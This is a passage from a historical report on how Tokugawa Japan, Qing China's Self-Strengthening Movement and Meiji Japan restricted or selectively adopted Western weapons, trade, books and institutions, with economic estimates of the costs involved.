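Gunsmiths made some improvements within the old design. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* reports that Kunitomo's smiths made barrels narrower and lighter over the years and began using screws in their locks. From the 1840s the Inoue workshop received more orders for heavy guns. A common size fired a ball of about 10 grams, but some customers now wanted guns that fired balls of about 380 grams, ten times the weight officials had treated as the threshold for a large gun. Warriors also kept practising marksmanship as a martial art, and its schools recorded their techniques in scrolls. They used these skills in ceremonies, competitions and hunts, where the old lock worked well enough.

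### Was it policy or peace?

The shogunate tried to control gunmaking. From 1607 it required Kunitomo's smiths to get permission for the guns they sold, forbade them to travel to other provinces or share their methods, and eventually paid them a stipend so that they would not look for other buyers. Under rules of 1696, Sakai's smiths had to report any order for a large gun to the magistrate at once, and orders for smaller guns every month.

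Officials read these reports. In May 1743 the shogunate's commander at Osaka Castle heard that two Sakai smiths had taken an order from the lord of Himeji for 800 new guns. Officials summoned both men and learned that the lord had sent 250 old guns for repair. From then on the smiths had to submit a written statement for any order of 50 guns or more. A lord considering rearming would have known that the shogunate would soon hear of it, so the rules may have prevented orders that the registers don't show. Some lords evaded the rules. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking and set up a hidden gun works in his domain.

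The rules also blocked sales that both smiths and peasants wanted. Sakai's smiths, short of work for decades, had long asked for permission to make hunting guns for peasants, but the authorities granted it only in 1746. Inspectors kept finding unregistered guns, which suggests that peasants wanted more guns than they could legally get.

Peace explains more of the fall in the lords' orders for guns. After 1638 Japan had no serious war for more than two centuries. The lords already had storehouses full of guns from the civil wars, and a matchlock lasts for generations if a smith overhauls it now and then, so it made sense to repair old guns rather than order new ones.

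Gun production recovered after 1752 while the reporting rules stayed in force, growing more than sixfold in the Inoue workshop. This suggests that the rules alone had not been holding production down. Most of the growth was in new guns for warriors, and the rules for warriors had not changed in 1746. Demand had risen by the end of the century. In the 1790s the shogunate began to encourage military training, Russian ships were appearing in northern waters, and teachers of gunnery found pupils throughout the country.

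The two explanations overlap, because the shogunate helped create the peace. It made lords spend alternate years in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages, and it monitored their castles and armouries. But these measures helped prevent war in general. Nobody had to ban the flintlock, because no lord expected to face another who had it. This fits the theory that restraint requires the absence of rivals, which is discussed in "Why some restrictions lasted and others did not".

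### The closed country

The absence of foreign rivals was partly luck and partly policy. The English left in 1623 because their trade was unprofitable, and the shogunate expelled the Spanish in 1624 and the Portuguese in 1639. In a series of orders in the 1630s, it also forbade Japanese people to leave the country or return from abroad. The shogunate feared that Christian converts would be loyal to foreign priests and kings, and the rising of 1637–38, in which many rebels were Christians, seemed to confirm this. It also wanted to stop the western lords from getting rich on foreign trade.

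Europeans and Japanese later called this policy *sakoku*, or "closed country", a term that a Nagasaki interpreter coined in 1801 when he translated a German traveller's essay. The country was never wholly closed, since Chinese and Dutch merchants traded at Nagasaki and the domains of Tsushima and Satsuma dealt with Korea and the Ryukyu islands. In this report's terms, the policy was a filter that kept out missionaries and the Portuguese but let in a small volume of goods and a good deal of news.

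The Dutch lived on Deshima, a tiny artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, and could not travel in Japan on business. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) describes how the shogun's agents bought the Dutch cargo and resold it to Japanese wholesalers. No one else could deal with the Dutch directly. By the nineteenth century the limit was one Dutch ship a year. Between 10 and 15 Chinese junks came each year at the height of that trade in the eighteenth century, but only three or four came by the 1820s.

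By the mid-1840s Japan's exports, mostly copper, came to 1.2 cents a person a year in Mexican silver dollars, the currency of trade in East Asia. In 1860, the first full year after the country opened, they came to 17 cents. This fourteenfold rise as soon as the restrictions ended leaves little doubt that they had held trade down.

### Books through Nagasaki

The shogunate filtered books too. In 1630 it banned a list of Chinese-language works by Matteo Ricci and other Jesuit missionaries in China. Educated Japanese could read Chinese, so these books were the easiest way for European ideas to reach them. The list included works on mathematics and engineering as well as religion, because priests had written them. Inspectors at Nagasaki searched the cargo of Chinese ships, and for a time they destroyed or returned even books that mentioned Christianity only in passing.

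The book ban went further than its purpose required, and in 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed it to allow books that did not actually teach Christianity. He wanted to reform the calendar and needed good astronomy to do it. Around 1740 he also told two scholars to learn Dutch. Until then, nearly all the Japanese who knew the language were hereditary interpreters at Nagasaki, who used it for trade.

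*Rangaku*, or "Dutch learning", grew from there. Its best-known work is the *New Book of Anatomy* of 1774. In 1771 the physician Sugita Genpaku and several colleagues took a Dutch anatomy text to the dissection of an executed criminal and found that its pictures matched the body, while the Chinese diagrams they had learned from did not. They spent about three years translating the text with almost no dictionary to help them. Japanese had no words for many of the parts, so they invented some, including the word for "nerve" that Japanese doctors still use. This codification was a private effort, and other scholars followed with books on astronomy, geography, medicine and chemistry. The shogunate set up a small office to translate Dutch works in 1811, but translation became a large state undertaking only after 1868.

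Dutch learning also had a reading public. Japan, unlike the Ottoman Empire, had a large commercial book trade. Yabuta found receipts among the Inoue gunsmiths' papers from a lending library that brought books to their house every two months.

Even so, Bernhofen and Brown point out that Japan applied very few of the Western inventions it learned of through the Dutch. In the 1850s people still spun cotton by hand, much as Europeans had in the mid-eighteenth century, and iron-makers worked in small batches like those of fifteenth-century Europe. A translated book can explain what a machine does, but a craftsman who has neither the machine nor help from someone who has used one must discover most of the practical details alone.

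The shogunate also restricted Dutch learning for political reasons. In 1828 officials found that Philipp Franz von Siebold, a German physician in Dutch service, had obtained maps of Japan. They expelled him the following year, and the court astronomer who had given him the maps died in prison. The shogunate used the knowledge of scholars of the West but did not let them criticise its foreign policy. In 1839 it arrested several who had objected to its treatment of foreign ships.

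### The gap in 1853

The shogunate had warning of the foreign threat. The Dutch had to submit a yearly report on world events, and from them and the Chinese the shogunate learned that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. It responded by softening its 1825 order to fire on any foreign ship that approached the coast. In 1852 the Dutch warned that an American expedition was on its way.

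A few people had tried to close the gap. Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki official who had bought modern guns from the Dutch, demonstrated Western drill to the shogunate near Edo in 1841, which impressed some officials and made others suspicious. The next year the authorities arrested him on charges that his rivals had helped bring. The domain of Saga, which had the duty of guarding Nagasaki, got further. In 1850 it started to build a furnace from a Dutch manual, and after repeated failures it succeeded in casting iron cannon.

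Commodore Matthew Perry arrived off Edo in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and a letter from the American president asking for trade and the use of Japanese ports. Most of the guns on shore were old and small. The shogunate had forbidden the lords to build large ships since the early seventeenth century, so it had no navy to meet him. The ban was one of the first rules it dropped after he left. When he came back in 1854 with a larger squadron, the shogunate signed a first treaty. A commercial treaty followed in 1858, and trade began in July 1859.

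When Perry appeared, the domains hurried to improve their own firearms and then bought foreign ones as soon as they could, according to the Nippon Foundation. Orders to Sakai's gunsmiths therefore rose at first and then fell away. The shift from matchlocks to Western rifles took little more than ten years, which suggests that the Japanese could have made it much earlier if they had thought they needed to. Long experience with shooting and metalworking must have helped.

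The delay reduced Japan's bargaining power. Its military weakness had been harmless until Western governments challenged it, but they then dictated treaties that capped Japan's tariffs at about 5 per cent and gave Western merchants access to several ports. In 1864, after further Japanese resistance, Western warships bombarded the port of Shimonoseki.

### What the closure cost in income

Countries that stay out of world trade are usually also poor, at war or centrally planned, so it is hard to tell how much income they lose by not trading. Bernhofen and Brown realised that Japan comes close to an experiment. Japan had competitive markets and well-recorded prices before it opened. Outsiders forced it to open, so the timing did not depend on how its economy was doing. It went from almost no trade to almost free trade within about seven years, and little factory technology arrived until later.

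Their question was how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–53 to afford, at the prices of that time, what it could have consumed if it had been trading. Let $p$ be the list of prices before trade, $c^a$ and $x^a$ the goods that the country consumed and produced without trade, and $c^f$ and $x^f$ what it would have consumed and produced with it. Without trade a country consumes what it makes, so $c^a = x^a$. With trade it consumes what it makes plus its net imports $T$, which count exports as negative. The gain is then

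$$\Delta W = p \cdot c^f - p \cdot c^a = p \cdot T - p \cdot (x^a - x^f)$$

Under competition, producers were already making the most valuable mix they could make at the old prices, so $x^a$ was worth at least as much at those prices as $x^f$. The last term is therefore zero or positive, and the gain can't exceed $p \cdot T$, the value of net imports at the old prices.

Suppose a bale of silk used to cost as much as two rolls of cotton cloth in Japan but exchanged for five abroad. If Japan exports 100 bales, it gets 500 rolls. The silk was worth only 200 rolls at the old prices, so the measured gain is 300 rolls. The true gain is somewhat less, because farmers have to convert better and better rice land to mulberry trees, so each extra bale costs more than the last.

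Bernhofen and Brown matched the trade of 1868–75 with prices from 1851–53 for about 52 goods. They found old prices for 96.5 per cent of exports by value but only 61 per cent of imports, and had to estimate the rest. Woollen cloth was especially hard to price because Japan had no sheep. They used the prices that a few bales from the Dutch and Chinese had fetched around 1830, which were two and a half to five times what similar cloth cost in Canton. This treats prices paid when the cloth was rare as a measure of how much the Japanese wanted the first pieces.

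Bernhofen and Brown estimated that trade would have added at most 8 to 9 per cent to Japan's income, and later put the figure at about 7 per cent. In 1971 the economist J. Richard Huber had suggested as much as 65 per cent, based on how far prices had moved. The real price of silk had doubled by 1869, and many imported goods became 30 to 75 per cent cheaper. But the gain also depends on how much people buy and sell at the new prices, and even in the mid-1870s imports were only about 4 per cent of national income.

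The estimate is an upper limit on Japan's loss from not specialising in what it was already good at. It leaves out any gains from larger markets or from learning new techniques, and Bernhofen and Brown chose early years so that foreign machinery would not affect the result. The estimate also depends on rough figures for national income in the 1850s and on the assumption that trade then would have looked like trade fifteen years later.

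The gain from trade in the 1850s cannot be multiplied by 200 years to estimate what Japan lost through isolation. A large part of that gain came from cotton and iron that the industrial revolution had made cheap. Between the 1780s and 1840, the real price of cotton cloth and yarn fell by three quarters and that of iron by three fifths. Japan therefore lost much less by restricting trade in 1700. Isolation may even have encouraged some industries, since Japanese farmers learned to produce the raw silk and sugar that the country had once imported.

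The loss from falling behind in technology was probably larger, but nobody has measured it. In the absorption equation given earlier, closing the country sets $T$, the openness term, close to zero. That does little harm while the technological frontier hardly moves, but a great deal once it speeds up, as it did from the late eighteenth century. An 8 per cent gain in income is worth about four years of growth at 2 per cent a year. If earlier contact would have started Japan's industrial growth even ten years sooner, the loss from the delay would have been more than twice the loss that Bernhofen and Brown calculate.

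## China's self-strengthening programme, 1861 to 1895

China had already lost one war to Britain when Perry's ships reached Japan in 1853. It lost another in 1860, when British and French troops marched on Beijing and the emperor fled. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war from 1850 to 1864, wrecked farming in much of the country and with it the government's tax revenue. In 1861 a group of officials set out to master Western weapons and steamships. Their programme, the Self-Strengthening Movement, ran until Japan defeated China in 1895.

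The Qing dynasty, which had ruled since 1644, wanted Western guns, ships and the machines that made them, but it also wanted to go on governing as before. Scholars of the time summed up the policy as "Chinese studies as fundamental, Western learning as useful", which makes it a clear case of selective adoption. The evidence supports only part of the usual criticism of the programme. Many people take the defeat of 1895 as proof that selective adoption can't work, and Chiculture, a Hong Kong website on Chinese history, says the reformers mistakenly believed that Western arms alone would make China strong and left the country dependent on foreigners.

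### What the reformers took and what they left

The programme's leaders were provincial governors who had become prominent fighting the Taiping, above all Zeng Guofan and his former staff members Li Hongzhang and Zuo Zongtang. The rebellion had forced the central government to let the provinces collect and spend much of their own revenue, including a new tax on goods in transit, the *lijin*. Governors could therefore build arsenals even though there was no national plan.

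Bo, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Military Investment and the Rise of Industrial Clusters*, count 30 munitions factories and four shipyards founded between 1861 and 1894. They argue that a governor's personal attitude to the West mattered more than coal or rivers in deciding where they were built. Zeng took his first factory with him when he moved from Anhui to Jiangsu. When Zhang Zhidong left Guangdong for Hubei, his successor complained about the half-funded arms factory Zhang had left behind, and the court let Zhang move it to Hubei. Zhang justified the move by pointing to Hubei's coal and waterways.

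The reformers wanted to absorb foreign technology, not just acquire guns. Elman (2004), in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*, follows the historian Meng Yue in listing what Zeng and Li thought a new industry needed: machines that make machines, a class of engineers, and translated technical books.

The reformers left alone the examination system, through which educated men became officials. Students at the government's new technical schools still had to prepare for it. In Shanghai they learned algebra, mechanics and metal casting while practising the eight-legged essay, the rigid eight-part composition that examiners demanded. Naval cadets at Fuzhou studied the *Classic of Filial Piety* alongside navigation. In the 1870s opponents blocked a special civil examination in mathematics, and in 1887 the Zongli Yamen, the office that handled foreign affairs,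 was still arguing that candidates should be allowed to take an examination in the subject. Men who understood steam engines could find work in an arsenal, but they ranked below the classical scholars there and had less chance of high office.

### The Jiangnan Arsenal

Li Hongzhang founded the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai in 1865 by taking over an American firm's machine shop, the largest foreign one in China. The firm's chief engineer stayed on as superintendent, and eight of its machinists and 600 of its workers came with him. The first 250,000 taels came mainly from the customs duties that Shanghai collected on foreign trade. (The tael was a unit of silver. A Chinese workman in the Fuzhou yard earned about five a month.)

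By the middle of 1867 the arsenal was making 15 muskets and 100 shrapnel shells a day, and 18 small howitzers a month. The government used these weapons against another rebellion in the north. The arsenal moved on to modern rifles in 1871 and had made 4,200 by the end of 1873, but they were worse than imported rifles and cost more. It did better with ships, building eleven between 1868 and 1876, ten of them warships. It made every part itself, including the engines, and five of the ships had iron hulls.

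When shipbuilding slowed, the arsenal turned to artillery. In the years before the war with Japan, it made quick-firing guns and large breech-loading guns with a range of 7,000 to 11,000 yards. By 1892 it had nearly 3,000 workers and more than 1,000 sets of machines. It never made enough for the army, so the government kept buying guns abroad, increasingly from Krupp in Germany.

The arsenal also ran China's most ambitious effort to codify Western technical knowledge in Chinese. In its translation department, John Fryer, an English missionary, worked with Chinese scholars who had taught themselves Western science. By June 1879 they had published 98 works, including 22 on mathematics, 15 on naval and military science and 13 on manufactures, and had finished another 45 that were awaiting publication. According to Fryer, the department had sold 31,111 copies in all. A book on Krupp guns sold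 904 copies in eight years, and one on coal mining sold 840 in nine.

Elman calls these numbers disappointing but not insignificant, since the buyers included some of the leading reformers of the 1890s. The department's books had little effect on the next generation of engineers, however, because teachers at the arsenal's own school avoided them. The Japanese government bought them until 1877, and some of the Chinese translations of Western science from this period probably had more influence in Japan than in China. Japan was soon publishing far more technical books than China, as "Meiji Japan's selective borrowing, 1868 to 1912" describes.

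### The Fuzhou Navy Yard

In 1866 Zuo Zongtang proposed a navy yard at Fuzhou, on the south-east coast, and expected it to need no foreign experts after five years. Prosper Giquel, a French naval officer, became its foreign director, and a Chinese official, Shen Baozhen, took overall charge. At its peak the yard employed 3,000 workers on 118 acres, with a tramway linking the workshops. It was probably the largest industrial enterprise in China.

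The yard launched 15 ships between June 1869 and February 1874. By July 1874 it had spent 5.35 million taels, well over the estimate. One reason was that the foreigners were paid 12,000 taels a month, while 2,000 Chinese workmen together earned 10,000.

The yard's schools taught shipbuilders in French and naval officers in English. The five-year course in naval construction was hard, and only 39 of the 105 students who began it remained at the end of 1873. In 1877 the yard began sending its best graduates to Europe. Twenty-six went that year, some to the Royal Naval College at Greenwich and others to France to study hulls, engines and mining. Two more groups followed in the 1880s.

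The foreign technicians left in 1874, and the yard went on building ships without them, as Zuo had wanted. This shows that Chinese workers and engineers had learned a good deal. But the yard completed only 19 ships between 1874 and 1897, compared with 15 in the five years before.

The yard's main problem was lack of money. Officials budgeted for it as if it were a traditional workshop, with no allowance for rising prices, growth or new machinery. After 1880 the Fujian customs stopped paying the full 600,000 taels a year that it owed. By the early 1890s it was paying between 200,000 and 300,000, and by 1895 less than 200,000. Corruption and nepotism used up part of the money that arrived.

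### Ahead of Yokosuka, then behind

Europeans and Japanese at the time generally agreed that China's naval yards were ahead of Japan's until the 1880s. Japan began its main yard, at Yokosuka, in 1865, also with French help. It budgeted 1.3 million taels for four years and spent about twice that, while China budgeted 4 million for five years at Fuzhou alone. In 1872 the Jiangnan Arsenal built a warship with 26 guns and a 1,800-horsepower engine. Yokosuka's largest wooden warships, from 1887–88, had 12 guns and 1,622 horsepower. Jiangnan had finished five iron-hulled warships by 1875, whereas Japan completed its first iron gunboats only after 1887.

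These comparisons come mostly from Meng Yue's tables of horsepower, guns and hull materials, so they are weak evidence of how well the ships worked. Wang (2022), in *Training Workers and Engineers*, warns that too few documents survive to judge Jiangnan's technical capacity properly, though Fuzhou's records are fuller.

China's shipbuilding was always behind Europe's, and the gap widened as ships changed. European yards had adopted the compound engine, which uses the same steam twice and so burns less coal, but China lacked the money to start building one until 1877. Navies then moved from iron and wood to steel. China's coal and iron lay far inland, and imported steel was too expensive, so Jiangnan finished one steel gunboat in 1885 and stopped building warships. In 1889 French engineers arrived in Japan to design steel warships, and the first modern one built at Yokosuka was faster and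 more powerful than its Jiangnan equivalent. Fuzhou, meanwhile, had gone 15 years without a foreign technician. That independence had looked like a success in 1874, but it may have cut the yard off from the next generation of designs.

The government also had other uses for its money. In the later 1870s its arms factories mainly made ammunition for Zuo's reconquest of Xinjiang, in the far north-west. In 1874 Japan sent three ships and about 3,600 men to Taiwan. Foreign observers thought China's steamers could deal with them, but Shen wrongly believed Japan had two ironclads, and China paid for a settlement. The historian David Pong, cited by Elman, argues that a naval battle then would have won the fleet more political support. Instead the government cut the budget for its two modern fleets to 4 million taels.

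Wang attributes China's slow progress in steamship building to officials' failure to see how much they would have to change, in institutions as well as in science, to import the skills and spread them. On this account, officials wanted the ships, and hostility to technology was not the cause.

### The Woosung railway

China's first working railway lasted little more than a year, because the government bought it and tore it up. It ran nine miles between Shanghai and Woosung (Wusong), near the mouth of the Yangzi. A company linked to the British trading firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. had bought the land for far more than the market price, ostensibly to build a road, and laid the rails without the government's permission.

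The company tested an engine on 14 February 1876, and the senior Chinese official in Shanghai, Feng Junguang, protested in writing within a week. Passenger trains still began running on about 30 June, and riding them became a fad. In October British and Chinese negotiators at Nanjing agreed that the Chinese government would buy the line. The company ran it until the handover in October 1877. Shen Baozhen, who had left the Fuzhou yard to become governor-general at Nanjing, had the track removed.

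Chinese officials gave many reasons for opposing railways, including that trains would disturb the *feng-shui* of the land, put carters and boatmen out of work, and carry foreign armies inland. Pong (1973), in *Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway, 1877*, objects that historians had never taken these reasons seriously, and explains Shen's decision to destroy the line by his patriotism. Shen wrote in 1867 that the best policy towards foreigners was to preserve China's sovereignty, and that self-strengthening served this purpose. He had no basic objection to railways under Chinese control, and the coal mines he opened in Taiwan in 1875 had a mechanised tramway. The Woosung line was different because foreigners had built it on Chinese soil by deception. When a British diplomat asked how the government would have answered a proper application from the company, an official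 of the Zongli Yamen replied that it would of course have refused.

Officials also worried that ships could unload at Woosung and send their cargo on by rail, making it easier to evade the customs duties that paid for the arsenals. When Feng raised this, the British consul refused to promise that the line would carry no freight. But Li Hongzhang, a fellow reformer who had tried to arrange a compromise, thought Shen's policy unrealistic.

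*Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (2015) instead reports that Shen ordered the line moved to Taiwan, and that it was lost because the government could not raise funds for projects that needed a lot of capital. Pong also records that Ding Richang, a fellow reformer, was planning a railway in Taiwan and asked for the Woosung equipment. Shen agreed, but nobody found the money, and most of the rails rusted on the island.

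Lack of money explains why nobody relaid the track, but not why Shen removed it from Shanghai, where passengers were paying to use it and a local newspaper reported that the line was making money. Shen's concern for sovereignty explains why he removed it. Superstition explains very little, at least in his case.

The loss of nine miles of track mattered less than the long delay in building more. By 1912 China had about 8,500 kilometres of railway. Japan, a far smaller country, had built over 7,000 by 1907. The delay also hurt the arsenals. Railways would have made it easier to bring inland coal and iron to the coast, and the lack of cheap steel ended warship building at Jiangnan.

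### What the wars tested

China fought two wars with its new weapons. In August 1884, during a conflict with France over Vietnam, eight French warships anchored beside the Fuzhou yard. Neither side had declared war, so the river forts had let them pass. China had more than 50 modern naval ships, over half of them built at home, but it kept them in four separate fleets. The Fuzhou squadron had eleven ships, all wooden and at least nine years old. The French destroyed nearly all of them in about 15 minutes. Li Hongzhang had sent only two ships from his northern fleet, then called them back, saying he needed them against Japan in Korea.

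Ten years later the southern commanders withheld their help from him in turn, and the northern fleet, known as the Beiyang, fought Japan almost alone. On 17 September 1894 the two sides met near the mouth of the Yalu River, between China and Korea, with twelve ships each. The Chinese ships had thicker armour and could fire a greater weight of shot in a single salvo, but the Japanese ships were faster and had more quick-firing guns, which could fire three times the weight of shot over a sustained exchange. Chinese gunners hit with 68 of their 679 shots, or 10 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for the Japanese. About half of the shells from China's biggest guns were solid and could not explode, and corrupt suppliers had filled some of the others with cement.

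The battle was a poor test of either country's shipyards. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, the Beiyang fleet's battleships came from Britain and Germany, while Fuzhou contributed an armoured cruiser. Of Japan's 32 warships, ten came from Britain and two from France. The battle was a better test of the schools, since nine of the twelve Chinese captains were Fuzhou graduates. They had learned navigation, but they lacked a unified navy and a reliable supply of ammunition.

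Elman finds that the Empress Dowager Cixi's spending on her Summer Palace neither emptied the treasury nor left the navy with nothing, although a shortage of funds did limit Li's plans for the fleet. Chiculture repeats the popular story that Cixi lost the war by spending the navy's money on the palace, but that spending can't explain why the other three fleets stayed out of the fighting.

Japan's victories on land decided the war by opening the road to Beijing and forcing the court to make peace. Fung (1996), in *Testing the Self-Strengthening*, concludes that Chinese soldiers had weapons about as good as those of the Japanese, and sometimes better. Even a British consul who was harsh about the Chinese army admitted that the troops he saw were well equipped. But the Chinese shot much less accurately, their soldiers and officers were less well trained, and they were outnumbered in the major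 battles. One English-language newspaper put the Chinese force at Pyongyang at 30,000 to 40,000, but later acknowledged it was much smaller.

Thomas Kennedy argued that more productive arsenals would have helped China, but he also concluded that firepower did not settle the war. This weakens the objection from historians that China lost because it hadn't industrialised enough to arm itself. Fung calls it a myth that China could have won by mobilising the whole country, as some historians have suggested, because the government had no means of doing so. Where China had more men, many were raw recruits or belonged to old-style units. One well-trained battalion, under Nie Shicheng, fought very well at the start of the war.

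The imported weapons worked, but the drill, command and supply behind them did not. China's filtering out of the institutions that make weapons useful was only part of the problem. A single naval command would not have required anyone to abandon Confucian values, yet when the court demanded one after 1885, it could not get the provinces to accept it. Other explanations start from the different threats that China and Japan faced, as discussed in "Why some restrictions lasted and others did not".

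### How 1895 rewrote the record

Few people expected China to lose. When war broke out, the foreign press generally predicted a Chinese victory, and Li told the British ambassador that he could crush the Japanese. Chinese warships had visited Japanese ports in 1886 and 1890, partly to show off, and a Japanese educator who toured the flagship was impressed by its guns and armour.

Elman argues that the defeat changed how people remembered the previous 30 years. Japanese writers began to see their success as the natural result of reforms begun in 1868, and Chinese writers saw their own country's reforms as a failure from the start. John Fryer's letters show how quickly opinion turned. In May 1895 he told a university president in California that his translations were selling as fast as he could print them, but in the same letter he predicted the gradual decay of the Chinese language and the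 "comparative uselessness" of his own years of work. Young J. Allen, an American missionary, blamed China's backwardness on superstition, opium and the examinations, and his account of the war became required reading for the 1896 provincial examination in Hunan. The view that guns and ships had failed suited reformers who wanted deeper political change.

Elman's argument is convincing about opinion, and it is a good reason to distrust any account that makes the outcome look inevitable in 1865. But his figures also show that the decline came long before the defeat. Jiangnan's shipbuilding slowed sharply after 1876, and Fuzhou was short of money from about the same time. Some critics also spoke out before the war. In the mid-1880s, the writers Ho Qi and Hu Liyuan were already attacking Li for building a navy when he should have been reforming the administration. The programme started well and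 then ran short of money, which is a different kind of failure from choosing the wrong things to borrow.

### Private industry and the arsenals

The programme may have had its largest economic effect after it ended. Before 1895 the government restricted private industrial firms, both Chinese and foreign. Li and others set up some civilian companies, but usually as what Chiculture calls "government-supervised, merchant-managed" enterprises. The China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, which Li sponsored in 1872, had 2.15 million taels in interest-free government loans and was the largest shipping firm in China by 1876. The peace treaty of 1895 gave foreigners the right to open factories, and the government then relaxed its limits on Chinese firms as well. In 1903 it set up a commerce department to encourage them.

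Bo and colleagues measured whether the arsenals helped the private firms that followed. They recorded when and where about 4,900 civilian firms opened between 1858 and 1937, across 1,432 counties, 16 of which had received munitions plants. A simplified version of their model is

$$\ln(1+n_{it}) = \beta M_{it} + \lambda_i + \delta_{pt} + \text{controls}$$

Here $n_{it}$ is the number of new firms in county $i$ in year $t$, and $M_{it}$ is 1 once the county has a munitions plant and 0 otherwise. The term $\lambda_i$ controls for permanent differences between counties, and $\delta_{pt}$ controls for anything that affected the whole prefecture, the next administrative level up, in a given year. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much more the rate of new firms rose in a county after it got a plant than in similar counties without one.

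Their estimate of $\beta$ is 0.334, which they report as 33.4 per cent more new firms. This isn't exactly a percentage increase in firms, because the model adds one to each count before taking the logarithm. In a county that would otherwise have had no new firm in a given year, the estimate implies an increase of about 0.4 of a firm, or two firms every five years. That is a large effect, since the average county got one new firm every 23 years.

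The effect was close to zero from the 1860s to the 1880s. It appeared in the 1890s and became large after 1900, about 20 years after a typical plant opened. Bo and colleagues conclude that the arsenals had created conditions for private industry that firms could not use until the government let them enter. If so, the limits on private firms deprived China of much of the civilian benefit of its military spending for up to 30 years.

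The timing fits this reading but doesn't prove it, because other things changed in 1895. The counties with plants were also unusual. Fourteen of the 16 were provincial or prefectural capitals, compared with 23 per cent of the rest, and five had foreign enclaves, which almost no other county had. Such places might have gained most from looser rules even without an arsenal. Bo and colleagues allow for these differences, and find much the same effect when they compare only provincial capitals. But the effect disappears when they look only at the 16 counties and test whether getting a plant earlier made a difference. The result therefore depends on how well the other counties show what would have happened in the 16 without plants.

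Using the industrial census of 1933, they also found that counties that had received 1 per cent more military investment before 1895 had about 0.6 per cent more civilian industrial output. To check that the money had not gone to places with better prospects, they counted the letters about Western technology that Zeng Guofan had exchanged before 1861 with men who later became governors. Counties near the seats of those governors got more arsenal money, and the investment predicted by these ties had almost the same effect on output. Zeng's letters about Confucian philosophy, which should have had nothing to do with industry, gave a much smaller and statistically insignificant result.

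The arsenals' effect seems to have spread mainly through local suppliers, scientists and banks. Inland arsenals bought coal and iron nearby because foreign supplies were expensive to bring in, and the local industries that supplied them grew. This did not happen in the treaty ports, where imports were easy to get. Counties with more military investment also had more scientists and many more banks. When Bo and colleagues account for the number of banks, the estimated effect of the arsenals falls from 0.58 to 0.17 and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

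The programme cost at least 55 million taels, which Bo and colleagues describe in one place as 3.5 per cent of national income and in another as 3.5 per cent of government expenditure. Only the second is plausible. If 55 million taels were 3.5 per cent of national income, that income would have totalled about 1,570 million taels over 34 years, or 46 million a year. For a population of some 400 million, that is little more than a tenth of a tael per person per year, when a Fuzhou workman earned 60.

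That spending was too small to industrialise China. The counties that had the plants gained, but there is no sign that neighbouring counties did, and the extra output came from more workers and machines rather than from higher productivity. In 1933, nearly 40 years after the programme ended, industry still produced only about 3 per cent of China's national income.

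## Meiji Japan's selective borrowing, 1868 to 1912

The Japanese army and navy that defeated China in 1895 were less than thirty years old. In 1868 samurai from a few domains in western Japan had overthrown the shogunate and set up a government in the name of the young emperor Meiji. Its founding statement, the Charter Oath, promised to seek knowledge throughout the world in order to strengthen imperial rule.

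Some Japanese reformers of the 1850s had favoured "Eastern morality, Western technology", a formula close to that of China's self-strengtheners. The Meiji government went much further, adopting Western machinery wherever it could afford to and replacing most of the country's institutions. It still filtered what it borrowed, mostly by choosing among foreign versions of an institution and by keeping foreigners from owning anything important.

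Historians disagree about which part of this programme made Japan an industrial country. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that it was the translation of Western technical knowledge into Japanese. Their paper, *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, has the best statistical evidence for any single policy.

### The Iwakura mission and the choice of models

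In 1871 Iwakura Tomomi, whose post was roughly that of prime minister, left Yokohama with a party of 107 ministers, officials and students. They spent nearly two years in the United States and Europe, aiming to begin renegotiating the unequal treaties and to study the West (Ohno, 2018, *The History of Japanese Economic Development*). The treaty talks failed because Western governments would not treat Japan as an equal while they saw its institutions as backward. This gave the Japanese government another reason to learn from the West. Japan recovered the right to try foreigners in its own courts in the 1890s and full control of its tariffs in 1911.

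The government borrowed different institutions from different countries. It modelled its navy and post office on Britain's, and the Tokyo police on the Paris police. The army began with French instructors and later turned to Germany, whose armies had beaten France in 1870–71.

Officials also dropped models that did not work. In 1872 they copied the American banking system, which had no central bank and let private banks issue notes against their gold reserves. Few banks wanted to hold the required gold, so the government relaxed the rule, and 153 banks opened. Inflation followed, and in 1882 the government founded the Bank of Japan, which took over issuing notes.

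The constitution caused the longest argument. Ōkubo Toshimichi, a member of the mission who ran economic policy after his return, wrote in 1873 that democracy was the better system in principle but that the Japanese were not ready for it, and he wanted institutions that fitted the people as they were. The writer Fukuzawa Yukichi replied, in effect, that this order was wrong and that a country should first reform people's minds, then its politics and laws, and import physical objects last because they were the easy part.

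Many intellectuals wanted a British-style parliament, while conservatives in the government preferred the German system, in which the monarch kept more power. The government cracked down on a popular movement for an early constitution, but in 1881 the emperor promised one within ten years. Itō Hirobumi, a senior official, then spent more than a year consulting German and British lawyers. The constitution of 1889 followed the German model, and the first parliament met in 1890.

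The Japanese changed even the European texts they followed. Van Den Berg (2018) points out in *Politics of codification in Meiji Japan (1868-1912)* that the civil code differed from the French and German codes on the crucial matter of the position of customary law.

### Foreign teachers and their replacements

The government hired about 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who worked for an average of about four years. They spent more than half of their time working for schools and the ministries that built railways, telegraphs and other public works. English speakers accounted for 59 per cent of the total time worked, French and Belgians for 17 per cent and Germans for 13 per cent. A Japanese purchasing agent had said before 1868 that buying a dead machine was not enough, and that the country also needed "a live machine", meaning someone who could teach its use.

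These teachers were expensive. In the early 1870s William Cargill, a British railway adviser, earned 2,000 yen a month while Iwakura earned 600. In 1874 foreign salaries took up 34 per cent of the Ministry of Industry's current budget.

Officials therefore planned from the start to replace foreign employees with Japanese ones. Most contracts ran for a fixed term and ended when the project did. The government sent its best students to foreign universities. It also founded an engineering college in Tokyo, where a Scot, Henry Dyer, devised a six-year course that ended with two years of practical work. From 1897, technical high schools trained mid-level factory engineers. By the end of the period, most foreign employees in Japan were teachers at private institutions.

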